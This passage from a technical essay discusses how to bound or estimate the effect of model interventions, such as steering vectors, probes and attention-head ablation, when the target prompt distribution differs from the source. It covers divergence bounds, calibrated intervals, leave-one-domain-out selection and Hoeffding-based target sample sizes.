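A researcher who doesn't know the target mix may still be able to put bounds on it. If at least 60% of target prompts will be type A, head 1 is guaranteed to have an effect of at least 0.42. Head 2 has the higher guarantee, because its effect is 0.6 for every mix.

Without named types, statisticians often limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

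which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. In a review, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give an interval for the average of normally distributed scores. For a standard deviation of $\sigma$, it is

$$\hat\theta \pm \sigma\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{2\rho}\right),$$

and it has at least 95% coverage for every target whose divergence from the source is at most $\rho$. To allow for a search as well, the researcher can replace 1.96 with a Bonferroni multiplier.

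The second term does not shrink with more data, and it is large even for small shifts. With 400 prompts, the sampling term is 0.098σ. Setting $\rho = 0.005$, roughly the divergence between a source with 90% type A and a target with 87%, adds 0.1σ and about doubles the interval. The researcher has to choose $\rho$ because the source data don't determine it. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest measuring the divergence between existing datasets that differ in a similar way, such as surveys from different countries.

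They also describe a measure that does not require choosing $\rho$. It finds the smallest divergence at which the average effect reaches zero and turns it into a number between 0 and 1, where values near 0 mean that only a large shift could reverse the effect. When the source average is positive, this number is

$$s = \inf_\lambda \mathbb E_P\!\left[e^{\lambda f(x)}\right].$$

For head 1, $s$ is about 0.30, which corresponds to a target with 25% type A. For head 2, $s$ is 0, because no mix of the two types changes its effect. The researcher can estimate $s$ from the effects on individual source prompts without knowing that the types exist. From this estimate, the researcher could have learned that head 1 is more fragile than head 2, but not whether the target differs enough from the source for this to matter.

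The divergence is infinite if the target contains inputs that never occur in the source, so none of these bounds covers a completely new type of prompt. The bounds can also be too pessimistic for ordinary shifts. In Jin and colleagues' data, worst-case intervals contained the other site's result often enough once their size had been set using the data, but they were far too wide.

### Treating the shift as random

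A less pessimistic model treats the shift as many small accidents. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, suppose that the probability of each small group of inputs moves up or down at random, with no preferred direction. The shift then increases the variance of every average by the same factor:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\delta^2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \delta \ge 1.$$

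Because $\delta$ is the same for every average, the researcher can estimate it from disagreement among several estimates of one effect. These could come from groups of prompts on which the true effect should be equal. Suppose there are $m$ estimates $\hat\theta_j$ with uncorrelated errors. The method averages them into $\bar\theta$, with weights $\alpha_j$ that favor the more precise estimates, and gives the interval

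$$\bar\theta \pm t_{m-1}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j \alpha_j(\hat\theta_j-\bar\theta)^2}{m-1}},$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

For example, five groups of prompts might give effects of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86, each with a standard error of 0.03. Ordinary sampling theory gives 0.78 ± 0.026 for their average. The estimates vary more than sampling error would explain, so the calibrated interval is 0.78 ± 0.079, three times as wide.

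Jin and colleagues found support for this model. Measured in standard deviations, the difference in participants' characteristics was usually at least as large as the remaining, unexplained difference. Intervals that used the first difference as a limit on the second had good coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

In these projects, every laboratory tried to run the same experiment on similar people. Jin and colleagues warn that the model may fail after a deliberate change, such as moving from university students to middle-aged participants. Using a steering vector on a new kind of task is probably more like that deliberate change.

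The two-head example also doesn't fit the model, because its shift is one large move in one direction. Five batches of source prompts would each have about 90% type A, so their estimates would be similar and the interval would stay narrow around 0.78. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe another way to estimate $\delta$, by comparing source averages with known target averages. If the researcher knew that the target had 30% type A, this method would widen the interval by at least 1.4 in each direction. The interval would then contain 0.06, along with almost every other possible effect. Reweighting uses the same information to find 0.06 directly.

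### Choosing across several domains

When source data come from several domains, such as writing styles or websites, the researcher can imitate a shift by leaving one out. With four domains, the researcher fits a probe or steering vector at every site on three of them and scores it on the fourth. After leaving out each domain once, the researcher picks the site with the highest average score and refits the probe or vector there on all four. For methods that fit nothing, such as ablating a head, this procedure is the same as averaging the effects measured in each domain. In the two-head example, treating the prompt types as domains gives head 1 an average of 0.3 and head 2 an average of 0.6.

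Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, state the assumption behind this procedure: the source domains and the target domain all come from one larger distribution of domains. The sample then consists of domains, not prompts. Suppose a site's effect averages 0.60 over six domains, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between them. Even with unlimited prompts in each domain, the standard error of that average is $0.15/\sqrt6 = 0.061$. If the effects are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for one new domain is

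$$0.60 \pm 2.57 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac16} = 0.60 \pm 0.42.$$

The winner's curse also applies when a site is chosen by its average effect across domains. If 32 sites are equally good and their effects vary independently between domains, the highest average over six domains exceeds that site's true average by 0.061 × 2.07 = 0.13. A fair measurement of the chosen site requires domains that were not used to choose it.

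Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of tests for image classifiers that must work in new domains. They trained networks with 20 random combinations of settings and compared three ways to choose among them. The first pools held-out images from all the source domains, the second leaves out one source domain at a time, and the third uses labeled images from the target domain. The table shows average target accuracy, in percent, for ordinary training.

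| Images used for choosing | All seven datasets | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source domains | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| One source domain left out at a time | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Target domain | 68.9 | 70.7 |

Leaving domains out did worse than pooling, but most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the link between a digit's color and its label changes between domains. Without that dataset, the difference is 0.8 points.

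Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a more careful rule in stages to avoid testing it on the data that inspired it. An early version scored settings by combining their average and worst results over left-out domains. It lowered target accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on images and 0.34 on product reviews, though only the second drop was clearly distinguishable from zero.

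Zaveri then measured how well 64 combinations of settings worked on every target domain in two other image datasets, and used the results to design a new rule. The rule keeps the 16 combinations with the highest pooled accuracy. It scores each of these by its average accuracy on left-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and picks the one with the highest score, which favors combinations that work consistently.

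Zaveri fixed this rule before testing it on two untouched datasets, wildlife photographs and car interiors, with 14 target domains in total. The rule was on average 0.097 points more accurate than pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better in five domains, by at most 2.7 points, and worse in nine, by at most 4.3.

On the source domains, all 14 chosen settings had better robustness scores, the quantity the rule was designed to maximize, than the settings chosen by pooling. That improvement did not carry over reliably to changed data. The results also contained a lot of training noise that isn't visible in the average. In 11 of the 14 domains, whether the difference was positive or negative depended on the random seed used for the final training run.

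After seeing these results, Zaveri compared nine alternatives to pooling, including the original rule, on all four image datasets. None met the study's criteria for further testing. Choosing the best rule on three datasets and applying it to the fourth lowered accuracy by an average of 0.425 points.

The interval allows a gain of almost one point, so the study does not prove that leaving domains out is useless. Zaveri suggests the procedure may do worse because it scores networks trained on fewer domains than the final network. A search over heads by ablation would not have this problem. Both studies involved choosing training settings for image classifiers, and sites inside a language model may differ more from one another than those settings do. Still, the studies give little reason to assume that a site chosen for consistency across known domains will do better on a new domain.

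### What a p-value after domain adaptation certifies

Domain adaptation methods change the source data to resemble the target, and a recent line of work combines them with selective inference. *Statistical Inference for Feature Selection after Optimal Transport-based Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Duong and Vo, 2024) studies the case of many labeled source examples and a few labeled target examples. Optimal transport matches the two sets at the lowest total squared distance and replaces each source example with a weighted average of the target examples matched to it. The lasso then selects features that predict the label in the combined data.

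Nguyen and colleagues correct each selected feature's p-value by conditioning on the set of features that the lasso selected after the matching. In an example with 120 repetitions, testing at the 5% level gave false positives 15% of the time with ordinary p-values and 5% of the time with corrected ones. Duong, Nguyen and Vo (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Sequential Feature Selection after Domain Adaptation*, do the same for a method that adds features one at a time.

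The null hypothesis in both papers is that a selected feature's coefficient is zero:

$$\beta_j = \left[(X_M^\top X_M)^{-1}X_M^\top \mu\right]_j = 0.$$

Here $X_M$ contains the selected features' values on the observed target examples, and $\mu$ contains those examples' expected labels. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the feature helps predict the labels of these particular examples, given the other selected features. The test requires normally distributed noise whose covariance the researcher knows or can estimate from separate data.

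This test is useful if the observed target examples are the ones the researcher cares about. It provides no information about a distribution from which no examples were observed. As with any test of association, a small p-value also doesn't show how well a probe would perform or what effect steering would have.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann point out that the lasso would often select different features on another dataset, so the p-values computed after selection would refer to different hypotheses. A p-value can be valid for one selection even if the lasso would not make the same selection again.

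### A small sample from the target

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to label a few cartoons. The same applies to interventions. A researcher who can score even a modest number of prompts from the target doesn't need to assume anything about how the target relates to the source.

Suppose the researcher freezes one site, with its direction and strength, and scores it on $n$ independent target prompts. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if

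$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this requires 738 prompts. Choosing again among $K$ sites on the target data requires a Bonferroni correction, which replaces $2/\alpha$ with $2K/\alpha$.

| Sites scored on the target | Prompts needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 3 | 958 |
| 32 | 1,431 |
| 1,024 | 2,125 |
| 16,384 | 2,679 |

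All the sites can share the same prompts, so choosing among 32 layers takes about twice as many prompts as checking one. It takes many more runs of the model, since each layer needs its own steered or ablated run. Using source data to shortlist three sites reduces the number of prompts and runs, but the shortlist may exclude the best site for the target.

A margin of 0.05 for every site guarantees only that the regret is at most 0.10, because the best site could score 0.05 too low and another site 0.05 too high. Liu and colleagues' bound on the source accuracy of their checkpoints doubles the margin for the same reason. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 among 32 layers would require 5,724 prompts.

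Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores within the range. If each answer either shows the behavior or does not, and the true rate is 0.80, the usual normal approximation requires only 246 prompts to check one frozen site. Scores that run from −1 to 1, like the effects of the two heads, require four times as many prompts under Hoeffding's inequality as scores that run from 0 to 1.

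You can still detect a large failure with a much smaller sample. With 50 target prompts and scores from −1 to 1, the guaranteed margin is 0.38. A measured effect near 0.06 would then be enough to reject the claim that head 1 still has an effect of 0.78.

You et al. ask why anyone with labeled target data would use them only to choose a model, since training on them often helps more. For a probe or steering vector, training on target data would mean refitting the direction on some of the target prompts and keeping the rest to measure how well it works. With only a few hundred prompts, the researcher may have to choose between improving the intervention and measuring its performance.
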